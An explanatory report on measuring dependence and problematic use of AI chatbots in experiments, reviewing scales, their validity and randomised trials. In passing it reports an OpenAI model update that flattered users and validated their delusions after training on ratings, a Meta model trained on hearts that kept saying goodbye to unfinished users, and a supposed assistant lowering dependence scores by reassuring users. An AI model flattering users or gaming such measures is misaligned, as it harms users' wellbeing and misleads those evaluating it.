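# Measuring dependence and problematic use of AI systems in experiments

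## What a dependence outcome is meant to capture

A person depends on an AI system when they would find it hard to stop relying on it, or would be worse off if they stopped. People now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI for work, study, advice and company, and researchers have begun to ask how many of them depend on these systems and whether this harms them. To find out, researchers use questionnaires and usage logs, pay people to go without a product for a while, and test what people can do unaided. In an experiment, the result of such a measurement is the *outcome*, which a change to the AI system may or may not affect.

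Suppose a company has two versions of the same assistant. It trained version A partly on *engagement signals*, which are data that a developer can train a system to increase, such as thumbs-up ratings, return visits and session length. In version A's case, the signals were ratings and return visits. Version B had the same training without them. The company gives each user one of the two versions at random and checks on the users after three months. A *restriction* is a limit on training a user-facing system to increase engagement signals, and it amounts to replacing A with B. The case for a restriction therefore depends partly on whether the people with version B are less dependent, in any sense that matters to them.

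Meta has run a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in whether training gave a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to a prediction that the user would react with a heart. They then randomly assigned users to the versions. Hearts are rare, about one per thousand messages, but their rate rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate model trained on expert annotations, fell by 4% and 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The experiment did not measure dependence, so it cannot show whether users were better or worse off.

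### Why time and satisfaction do not settle it

People may spend less time with version B because it freed them from a habit, because it answered their questions faster, or because it answered so badly that they gave up. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and daily, weekly or monthly returns are evidence that it is useful. Both readings are reasonable, but people may also return every day because they cannot stay away.

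Training on engagement signals does not always lengthen conversations. In Meta's experiment, the versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. A shorter session is therefore weak evidence about how a developer trained the system, and weaker evidence about how the system affects the user.

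User satisfaction has a worse record as a measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, after training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a trial that compares two versions of a product on live users) seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, then found the model flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger, and began withdrawing it within days. It suspects that the new reward contributed, in combination with other changes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises Hill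 and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the version had won its tests because users returned more often.

There is broader evidence that users can approve of conversations that may not benefit them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts what users believe, what they value or how they act. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers allow that this may reflect a lasting wish to defer to Claude, and not just a passing preference that users would come to regret, but in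 either case a high rating doesn't establish that the conversation benefited the user.

The company also trained version A to raise these outcomes, so even before the experiment, it was likely to get better ratings and more return visits than version B. That result would show that the training worked.

### Heavy use and harmful use

*Reliance* means using an AI system for something one would otherwise do alone, with other people or with other tools. It is neither good nor bad in itself. A programmer who chooses to work with an AI assistant eight hours a day, and stops work at six, relies on it. She also depends on it, much as a rural commuter depends on a car, because her work would slow badly if she lost it.

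A man opens a chatbot only at bedtime. He means to spend ten minutes and is still typing an hour later. He has resolved several times to leave his phone in the kitchen, but has never managed it for more than two nights in a row. This is *impaired control*, which means using more than one intended or failing when one tries to cut down. He is also short of sleep and makes mistakes at work because of it. This is *functional impairment*, or damage to sleep, work, study or relationships caused by the use. *Problematic use* is use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The man's use meets both conditions, even though he spends only an eighth as many hours on it as the programmer does.

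Dependence becomes harmful when it also brings impaired control, loss of ability or damage to other parts of life. The programmer could therefore be harmed even without any late nights, if she needed to find a bug on her own and no longer could. Some lost skills matter less. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not consider people disempowered because they use GPS and no longer navigate by the stars, unless that skill was integral to judging or acting well.

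Survey data support the distinction between amount of use and harm. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults who had taken part in an earlier experiment. Scores for problematic use correlated at 0.44 with how often people used AI, and at 0.69 with how much they used it to manage feelings and difficulties (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). Some of the gap between these correlations may be an artefact, because the problematic-use scale includes turning to AI for relief from anxiety. Even so, a correlation of 0.44 is far too weak to use frequency as a measure of problematic use.

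*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance as emotional reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, and rejects any threshold of quantity. It codes harm separately. In 114 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, the study found behaviours relevant to over-reliance in 63.2% and visible harm in 10.5%. Transcripts miss any harm that users never mention, so the true gap between the behaviours and harm is probably smaller. But an experimenter who treated the behaviours as harm would still count many conversations without visible harm.

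Researchers have no standard terms for dependence and related problems. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, arranges three terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. This ordering fits poorly with Vasiliu's own definition of dependence, which requires neither loss of control nor clear impairment. Neither of the two main psychiatric manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, includes a disorder of chatbot use, so researchers cannot check a score against a clinical diagnosis.

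### What researchers have measured so far

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 peer-reviewed studies, 21 of them from 2025, selected from 1,664 records found in a July 2025 search of two large databases. It sorts the studies that gave a usable definition into three strands. Studies of compulsive use borrow from research on gambling and gaming, and look for preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. Studies of cognitive over-reliance examine people who hand over thinking they would otherwise do themselves, and who may lose the ability to do it. Studies of emotional dependence examine attachment to the system and distress when it is gone. A couple of studies belong to more than one strand.

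The reviewers then found that what a study set out to examine often differed from what its questions measured. Of the six studies on emotional dependence, four used questions about addictive or compulsive behaviour and only one used questions about attachment. Of the seven studies on cognitive over-reliance that they could compare, two measured over-reliance. The reviewers acknowledge that others might classify the questions differently, but some cases are hard to dispute. One study of students added up answers about finding it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, seeing it as like an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. The man with the phone in bed would agree with the statement about stopping, the programmer with the one about finding information, and a lonely user perhaps only with the one about friendship, yet all three could get the same score.

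Such a scale lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects what it is named after. Dagnino and colleagues worry in particular about questions that measure frequency of use or preference but are scored as dependence. They suggest that much of what researchers label AI dependence may be useful delegation, the kind people have long done with calculators and search engines. They want new scales to separate intensity of use from impairment and distress.

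Scores can also be too low. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI. As a group, however, these 74 had scores on existing measures that did not indicate dependence. They may have meant what this report calls heavy reliance, since participants described dependence as a mix of chronic use, efficiency and delegation. But participants also wrote of fading abilities and of feeling inadequate, which looks like a harm that scales modelled on addiction were not designed to detect.

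Almost all the studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review were surveys, and most were *cross-sectional*, meaning that researchers questioned people only once. More than half drew on college or university students, and 17 of the 37 came from China. In all four studies that related compulsive use to depression, more depressed respondents scored higher on compulsive use. A one-time survey cannot show whether using the chatbot made them depressed, whether depression led them to use it, or whether something else, such as losing a job, caused both.

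### Reading the difference between two versions

*Random assignment* removes this difficulty for the two-version example. If chance alone decides who gets version A, then lonely people, programmers and poor sleepers fall into both groups in similar proportions, and so do people who differ in ways that nobody thought to record. With enough users, a difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce comes from the versions. That difference is the *treatment effect*. With the restriction as the treatment,

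treatment effect = average score with version B − average score with version A,

so a negative number means that scores were lower under the restriction.

A difference in raw points is hard to interpret without knowing the scale, so researchers usually convert it to an *effect size* by dividing it by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suh and colleagues used a ten-question scale, scored from 1 to 5, with an average of 1.62 and a standard deviation of 0.68. If version A users averaged 1.62 and version B users 1.48, the effect would be −0.14 points, or about −0.2 standard deviations (−0.14 / 0.68). The typical version B user would have answered one or perhaps two of the ten questions one step lower. An experiment needs roughly 400 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5% significance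 level.

These calculations do not establish construct validity. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 could estimate quite well how much users liked the new model. The mistake was treating that as an estimate of whether the model was good for them.

Two questions therefore apply to every measure of dependence. The first is whether it separates harm from reliance that people value. If version B is simply a worse assistant, the programmer will use it less and get less done. Total hours will fall, and an experimenter who chose hours as the outcome would report that the restriction worked. Her reduced use would not change a good measure of harmful dependence, but the measure would fall if the man with the phone in bed found it easier to stop.

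The other question is whether the measure can be *gamed*, meaning that it changes without a change in what it is meant to measure, whether a developer intends this or it is a side effect of training. In Meta's experiment, messages containing the word "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the share of replies containing it rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two versions trained on hearts. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished, which Meta did not intend. A dependence score could be gamed in the same way once a developer trains on it or uses it to choose between releases. Some risk remains even if no developer does, because the assistant talks every day with the people who will later fill in the questionnaire. An assistant that tended to reassure users about their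 habits could lower their scores even if they still went to sleep just as late.

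## Self-report scales of problematic use and dependence

Most studies of AI dependence use self-report scales. People rate how well a set of statements describes them, and the researcher adds up or averages the answers. A scale takes a few minutes to complete and can cover experiences that usage logs don't record, such as trying to stop and failing. By early 2026 Vasiliu had found at least seven scales for chatbot use. In the experiment with versions A and B, a researcher could give every user one of these scales after three months and compare the two groups' average scores. The meaning of a difference would depend on which statements the scale contains and how its makers chose them.

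### How researchers build a scale

Many of the scales go back to the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who argued that behavioural addictions such as gambling share six components. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, apply them to chatbots:

- *salience*: the activity dominates a person's thoughts;
- *tolerance*: the person needs more of it to get the same effect;
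- *mood modification*: the person uses it to change how they feel;
- *relapse*: the person cannot cut down when they want to;
- *withdrawal*: the person feels bad when they cannot do it;
- *conflict*: the activity gets in the way of work, study, relationships or other parts of life.

Relapse is close to impaired control, and conflict is close to functional impairment. The other four components are weaker evidence of harm. A novelist may think about her book all day, write for longer each year, feel better when she writes, and become irritable on days when she can't. She arguably shows all four, but few people would say she needs treatment.

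The quickest way to make a scale from the model is to write one statement for each component. A six-item scale of problematic conversational AI use was adapted this way from an existing scale of social media addiction. Respondents answer from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* gives the example of feeling an urge to use AI "more and more", which corresponds to tolerance. Another statement, in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, is about having tried to cut down "without success", which corresponds to relapse. The two components count equally towards the score.

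*Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough example, the Conversational AI Dependence Scale (CAIDS), built for Chinese college students. The researchers thought that scales borrowed from work on social media and smartphones missed problems peculiar to chatbots, such as letting the chatbot do one's thinking. They asked 64 students to rate their own dependence from 1 to 9 and interviewed the 31 who rated it above the average of 7.88. They then wrote 51 statements in eight groups, based on the interviews and older questionnaires. Five groups came directly from Griffiths's model, and the other three covered social dysfunction, "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing".

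Then 547 students rated the statements, and the team ran a *factor analysis*, which identifies sets of statements that people tend to answer alike. The method assumes that an unobserved quantity, the factor, partly determines each answer. A statement's *loading* is the strength of the link between the factor and the answers to that statement. If a single factor accounts for the relation between two statements with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Chen and colleagues dropped statements that loaded weakly or on several factors at once. Twenty statements remained, in four sets: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. Virtual intimacy and cognitive outsourcing, which were supposed to capture what is different about chatbots, did not form separate sets.

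A *confirmatory* factor analysis tests such a structure on new people by comparing the correlations the structure predicts with those in the data. Researchers usually report several measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) has a maximum of 1, and many researchers want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 for a perfect fit, and values much above 0.08 count as poor. With 687 new students, the CAIDS had a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.07, an acceptable fit.

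*Internal consistency* is the degree to which the statements in a scale go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Suh and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.87 for their ten statements, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.40. Twenty statements with an average correlation of only 0.25 would reach the same alpha. A long scale can therefore look consistent even if its statements have rather little in common.

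High internal consistency doesn't establish that a scale measures one thing. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, obtained an alpha of 0.91 from 301 adults, but their single-factor model fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.82 and an RMSEA of 0.18. They also ran the exploratory and confirmatory analyses on the same sample. They still concluded that the scale was valid and reliable.

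To check *retest reliability*, researchers give the scale twice to the same people, some weeks apart. If nothing has changed in their lives, the scores should agree. This matters in an experiment because random fluctuation in the answers hides part of the effect:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability.

With a reliability of 0.7, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would appear as 0.17, and the experiment would need about 560 people on each version instead of 400. A scale with good retest reliability may still fail to detect a change. People may give the same answers each time because the statements describe their general attitude to technology, which a new version of an assistant is unlikely to alter in three months.

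A scale can pass all these tests without anyone having checked whether high scorers are worse off. To check this, researchers mostly compare its scores with scores on other questionnaires, such as those measuring loneliness or depression.

### What the available scales contain

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS), by Yu, Chen and Yang (2024), is among the best-known scales. Suh and colleagues list or describe its eleven statements. Three are about control: opening the chatbot without meaning to, spending too much time on it despite problems, and failing to cut down. Three are about harm: losing sleep, postponing tasks, and losing interest in other activities. The other five cover lingering thoughts about the chatbot, spending more and more time with it, hiding how much one uses it, turning to it for relief from helplessness or anxiety, and being anxious or irritable without it.

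Published descriptions of the scoring disagree. Vasiliu gives answers from 1 to 4 and totals from 11 to 55, but eleven answers of at most 4 cannot add up to more than 44. Suh and colleagues give a range of 11 to 44, and Tiring and İslamoğlu also describe the original as a four-point scale, so the right range is almost certainly 11 to 44. Five-point versions, such as the one Tiring and İslamoğlu used, have a maximum of 55. The difference matters when comparing averages across studies, because someone who always chooses the highest answer scores 44 on one version and 55 on the other.

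Other researchers adapted the criteria for gaming disorder. The American psychiatric manual lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, including preoccupation, loss of control, deceiving others about the amount of play, and loss of a job or relationship. A diagnosis requires five of them within twelve months. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, wrote statements about generative AI for all nine. They tested these on 1,508 people in China and the United States and arrived at a 31-item scale. The short form, PUGenAIS-9, keeps the statement with the highest loading for each criterion. However, the statement that best represents its group statistically is not necessarily the best indicator of harm. With only one statement per criterion, a single careless answer can also decide whether a person appears to meet it.

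The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight statements, which are combined into a single score. They cover trusting a chatbot's answers too much, consulting it compulsively and struggling to manage without it. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, tested a Spanish version on 200 students in Paraguay. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the students' backgrounds and studies. Scores had no significant relation to depressive symptoms. This could mean that the students' dependence did them little harm, that the scale mostly measures ordinary reliance, or that 200 students were too few to show a relation.

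The Large Language Model Dependency Scale (LLM-D12) gives separate scores for two kinds of reliance. Six statements concern *instrumental dependency*, such as feeling less confident about decisions without the model, and six concern *relationship dependency*, such as treating the model as a genuine companion. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, point out that a single total would hide the difference between using AI heavily to save time and using it to cope with loneliness. The two subscales do not separate harm from benefit, because a person can rely on a model for work or for company with or without damage to the rest of their life. Tran and colleagues accept this and do not treat a high score in itself as a sign of dysfunction.

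The Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) comes from research on emotional dependence on a partner. Researchers adapt it by replacing the partner with a chatbot, as in "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available". Some statements make less sense after this change. Milton and colleagues also asked young adults whether they felt an unbearable emptiness when a chatbot distanced itself from them, and it is unclear how someone who uses a chatbot for coursework would interpret that question.

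Some researchers define dependence as a loss of ability. In *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe it as a state in which students surrender their cognitive autonomy and can no longer finish academic tasks without AI. The addiction model leaves out this possible harm, but a questionnaire is a poor way to establish it because students may misjudge what they could do unaided.

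| Scale | Statements and answers | People tested | Structure and fit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCUS | 11, from 1 to 4 (1 to 5 in the Turkish version) | 301 Turkish adults | One factor; α 0.91, CFI 0.82, RMSEA 0.18 | Tiring and İslamoğlu |
| PUGenAIS-9 | 9, one for each gaming criterion | 1,508 to develop it and 1,426 to test it, in China and the US | Same structure across nationality and gender | Sun and colleagues |
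| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8, from 1 to 7 | 200 students in Paraguay | One factor; α 0.83, loadings 0.54 to 0.87 | Barrios and colleagues |
| CAIDS | 20, from 1 to 6 | 547 and 687 Chinese students | Four factors; α 0.86 to 0.94, CFI 0.92, RMSEA 0.07 | Chen and colleagues |
| LLM-D12 | 12, from 1 to 6 | 386 adults in Spain | Two factors; α 0.86 (instrumental) and 0.85 (relationship) | Tran and colleagues |
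| ADS-9, adapted to chatbots | Answers from 1 to 5 | 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 | Researchers compared single statements | Milton and colleagues |

None of these scales has a threshold that marks where harm begins. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no cut-off. For the PCUS, Suh and colleagues cite the original distribution, in which a total of 26 marks the top tenth of respondents. That is an average of 2.4 per statement, still on the "disagree" side of a four-point scale. Sun and colleagues estimate that 5–10% of people have problematic use, but they used a statistical method that groups respondents with similar answers, so the figure is the size of a high-scoring group rather than the share of people with a disorder. Vasiliu cites studies using other scales that put the share at 24% of Chinese adolescents and 33% of Zimbabwean undergraduates. Because the questions and thresholds differ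 so much, these percentages don't show which group is worse off.

### Two people with the same total

The table shows how two people from the previous section, the programmer and the man with the phone in bed, might answer four statements like those in these scales, first with version A and then with version B. The answers are invented and range from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Programmer, version A | Programmer, version B | Man, version A | Man, version B |
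|---|---|---|---|---|
| I become fully absorbed when I use it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I always need it to be available | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| I have tried to cut down and failed | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| I lose sleep because of it | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The programmer and the man both have a total of 10 with version A and 6 with version B, but their totals fall for opposite reasons. The programmer finds version B a worse assistant, so she no longer gets absorbed in her work with it and cares less whether it is available. The man finds version B easier to stop using and sleeps normally again. An experimenter who looked only at totals would count both drops as equal successes.

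Counting only the last two statements leaves the programmer's score at 2 but lowers the man's from 7 to 3. Researchers can do this with answers they have already collected, provided that the scale included such statements and the report of the experiment gives more than the total score.

### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argue, as Suh and colleagues summarise it, that intensive use of ChatGPT is not a pathology unless there is clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and functional impairment. Sun and colleagues take up their criticism of at least four existing scales. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues think the makers of most of these scales assumed that using generative AI leads to addiction and wrote the statements accordingly. They also criticise the scales for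 small samples and for using the same people to develop and validate a scale.

Kardefelt-Winther raised a similar concern about the internet before ChatGPT existed. He warned against calling frequent use problematic when people can control it and it does not disrupt their lives, and in a 2017 article he asked whether apparent internet disorders were better understood as ways of coping. For example, a widow who talks to a chatbot every night may score high on salience and mood modification because she is grieving. A less engaging chatbot might lower her score without easing her grief, and take away a source of comfort.

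In a satirical 2021 study, Satchell and colleagues took statements from well-known social media addiction scales and reworded them to be about spending time with friends. They tested the new scale in the usual way on 807 people and found a plausible factor structure and good retest reliability over four weeks. By the usual method of classification, 69% of respondents were addicted to their friends. The study shows that a scale can meet the standard statistical requirements and still label something normal and valuable as an addiction, though it doesn't prove that nobody is addicted to social media or chatbots.

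Shen and colleagues reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also harmful. They collected posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and analysed 334 in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. Another spent entire days entering prompts and reading the resulting stories, at the expense of schoolwork.

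These accounts are good evidence that some people suffer impaired control or functional impairment. They can't show how common either is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession" and kept only posts by people who said they had the problem. For the same reason, the percentages describe what people who consider themselves addicted choose to mention. The sample also leans towards particular uses. Shen and colleagues classed 125 entries as escapist role-play and 86 as companionship, but only 13 as "epistemic rabbit holes", in which the appeal comes from seeking information.

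The critics and Shen and colleagues can both be right. Some people lose sleep, schoolwork and relationships to chatbots, but most people with a raised score on a general scale may not. Sun and colleagues take a middle position. They note that no recognised addiction consists of functional dependence alone, and think that emotional reliance has more addictive potential. For an experiment, it matters less whether the outcome is called "addiction" than whether it includes the impairments that both sides consider important.

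### Which statements young adults agree with

Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 young adults using statements from several scales and compared the 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI with the other 216. They counted a statement as distinguishing the groups only if it correlated with self-described dependence and the two groups' responses differed by more than 0.7 standard deviations.

One statement that passed was about becoming fully absorbed. The median answer on a four-point scale was 3 in the dependent group and 1 in the other group. Statements about wanting chatbots always to be available, relying on them too much, and feeling uneasy without them also passed. Several statements of enthusiasm passed too, such as that chatbots are exciting or that the respondent would like to use them at work. People who called themselves dependent tended to value AI more.

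Statements about failed attempts to cut down, difficulty controlling use, lost sleep, interference with other activities and damaged relationships did not pass. The median answer to all five was 1, the lowest possible, in both groups. They correlated more weakly with self-described dependence than the statements about absorption, availability, relying too much and unease, which had correlations of 0.44 to 0.50. The correlation was 0.20 for damaged relationships, 0.27 for lost sleep and for failed attempts to cut down, and 0.34 for difficulty controlling use.

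Statements about lost sleep and failed attempts can still be useful for measuring harm. Milton and colleagues compared them with what young adults mean by dependence, and one of their questions had mentioned that people are also "dependent" on glasses to see. Someone who relies on a chatbot in that way would agree with statements about availability and disagree with those about lost sleep, and a measure of harm should pick up that difference. The low medians also suggest that impaired control was rare in this group, where only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship. Two large groups can hardly differ by 0.7 standard deviations on a statement that nearly everyone rejects.

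The results do show a problem with scales that mix the two kinds of statement. Among ordinary users, differences in the total will come mostly from statements about absorption, availability and the like, because people's answers vary on those. Suh and colleagues added the statement about absorption to their version of the PCUS and left out those about failed attempts and anxiety without access, which another scale in their survey already covered. Their total therefore reflects engagement somewhat more than the original does, although it keeps the statements about sleep, postponed tasks and lost interests.

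### Motives and problematic use a year later

People's reasons for using AI may be a better guide to harm than frequency or absorption. Suh and colleagues recorded four motives among 114 participants in August 2024 and measured problematic use a year later. The motives were instrumental (finding things out or improving one's abilities), entertainment, social contact, and escape from stress or responsibility. Each predicted more problematic use. Participants whose overall motivation, the average of the four, was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.37 points higher on the 1-to-5 scale of problematic use.

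They then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a link between two things passes through a third. They multiplied the strength of the link from motivation to the third thing by the strength of the link from there to problematic use. One candidate was *emotional purpose*, meaning that people used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties. The other main candidate was frequency of use. For overall motivation, the results were

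through emotional purpose: 0.58 × 0.55 = 0.32,

through frequency: 0.33 × 0.29 = 0.10.

The total link was about 0.54, so emotional purpose accounted for about 60% of it and frequency for 18%. These shares come from separate models, so they should not be added together. Emotional purpose also accounted for more of the link than frequency did when each motive was analyzed separately, including the instrumental one. People may come to a chatbot for practical help and end up using it for comfort.

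Suh and colleagues repeated the analysis without the scale's statement about relief from anxiety, to check that it had not produced this result. The links through emotional purpose remained, at 0.22 to 0.35 depending on the motive, so overlapping wording doesn't explain the whole result.

The timing of the measurements is a more serious weakness. Participants reported their motives a year before the outcome, but they reported emotional purpose and problematic use in the same survey. Using AI for comfort may have made their use problematic, or people whose use was already problematic may have begun to seek comfort from it. Suh and colleagues describe a "drift" towards emotional use, but they had no earlier measurement of purpose to compare against. Emotional use is also not harmful in itself. A restriction that stopped people from talking to an assistant about their troubles might lower the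 risk for some and take useful support from others.

The scores also show a strong *floor effect*, meaning that they bunch at the bottom of the scale and leave little room to detect a reduction. Only seven of the 114 people averaged above the midpoint. The 0.14-point reduction in the previous section's worked example is nearly a quarter of the 0.62 points by which the average could fall. People who dropped out before the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so those who stayed may have been at lower risk than the original group.

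Age was the only personal characteristic reliably linked to the outcome, with older participants scoring higher. Researchers developed several of these scales on students, who may not be the people most at risk.

### Statements that carry information about harm

Of the four parts of the CAIDS, Chen and colleagues found that uncontrollability correlated at 0.44 with how often students used AI, and negative impact at only 0.21. Despite its name, the uncontrollability part includes frequent use and growing tolerance. The negative-impact part covers conflict with other activities and a decline in social adaptation and competence. The order was reversed for social media addiction scores, which correlated at 0.30 with uncontrollability and 0.53 with negative impact. In a further survey, negative impact and withdrawal were also more closely linked to signs of poor adjustment than the other two parts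 were.

So statements about negative impact seem to measure more than heavy use. Part of their correlation with social media addiction may come from similar wording, because that scale also has statements about conflict and withdrawal. Withdrawal is harder to interpret. Its correlation with social media addiction (0.52) was almost as strong as that of negative impact, but the CAIDS withdrawal statements are about unpleasant feelings when the network fails or a server crashes. The programmer would have those feelings if her assistant went down an hour before a deadline. Withdrawal is evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show whether the dependence is harmful.

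The most informative questionnaire items on problematic use are those about failing to cut down, using AI for longer than intended, losing sleep, neglecting work or study, and damaging relationships. Items about availability, absorption, enthusiasm and increasing use are much less informative, because a satisfied user could agree with all of them. Hiding one's use is also ambiguous, since a student may do it out of shame about a compulsion or because the university forbids AI in coursework.

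Even one of the better statements, "I tried to cut down and failed", can mislead, because only people who have tried can agree with it. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot and sees no reason to change will disagree, as will someone who has no problem. If the restriction in version B made people more aware of their habits, more of them might try to cut down and fail, and the restriction would appear to have made things worse. Researchers could detect this by asking separately whether people wanted to use AI less, whether they tried, and what happened.

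The usual statements about harm require people to judge its cause. To agree that they lose sleep *because of* AI, people have to work out why they sleep badly, and they may be wrong. An experiment that randomly assigns people to one of two versions of an assistant can avoid this problem. The researcher can ask both groups when they went to sleep, without mentioning AI, and attribute a difference between the groups to the versions. People are then also less likely to answer according to what they think of the assistant.

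Experiments need many participants to detect changes in rare harms. If 10% of people lost sleep with version A and 7% with version B, a researcher would need about 1,350 people on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Suh and colleagues recommend recruiting more heavy users and people who already have difficulty controlling their use. If 40% of such a group lost sleep with version A and 28% with version B, the same proportional reduction, about 240 people on each version would be enough. The result would apply to people like the man with the phone, but the researcher would still need a broader sample to find out how the restriction affected people like the programmer.

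## What the scales showed in randomised trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports a randomised trial with two of these scales among its outcomes. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a conversation type (personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked), which made nine groups of about 109 people. The participants' conversations contained more than 300,000 messages, or about eleven per person per day.

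The trial's four main outcomes were loneliness, how much people socialised with others, emotional dependence (measured with the ADS-9) and problematic use (measured with the PCUS).

### The assigned conditions

In the October 2025 revision of Fang and colleagues' paper, neither the mode nor the conversation type significantly affected loneliness or socialising. People assigned to personal topics scored 0.087 points lower on dependence (p = 0.05) and 0.041 points lower on problematic use (p = 0.04) than people who could talk about anything. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect. Neither difference remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

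The correction matters because comparing two modes with a third, and two conversation types with a third, on four outcomes takes 16 tests. If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Two borderline results out of 16 are therefore weak evidence that personal conversations reduce dependence.

The first version of the paper reported that the voice modes initially seemed to protect against loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot, especially with the neutral voice. The researchers had assigned the mode, but participants chose how much to use it. People who talk to a neutral voice for twenty minutes a day may differ in many ways from those who type for twenty minutes a day, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison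 between them. The revised version found no significant effect of condition, and that result rests on random assignment alone.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one. The first version reported that participants were on average less lonely at the end, but they might have become less lonely anyway. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or, for comparison, play text-based word games without one, for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships, although a trial of that size would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

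### Why heavier users had worse scores

The result that attracted the most attention was that people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the four weeks lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and socialised less, whatever condition they were in. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of reading this as a dose-response curve, in which more chatbot use leads to more harm.

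The researchers randomly assigned the mode and the topic, but not how long participants used the chatbot. Suppose a participant's partner leaves him in the second week. He talks to ChatGPT more because he has nobody else to talk to in the evenings, and he is lonelier in week 4 than in week 1. His data would fit the pattern of heavier use and greater loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on him, or had made the month slightly easier.

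Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores at the start of the trial. This accounts for some of the differences that already existed, but not for later events such as a break-up. Some of the earlier differences remain because questionnaires measure them imperfectly. If a scale has a retest reliability of 0.7, about 30% of the variation in people's underlying tendency remains after adjusting for the first score. Heavier use can therefore still be associated with worse final scores simply because lonelier people use chatbots more.

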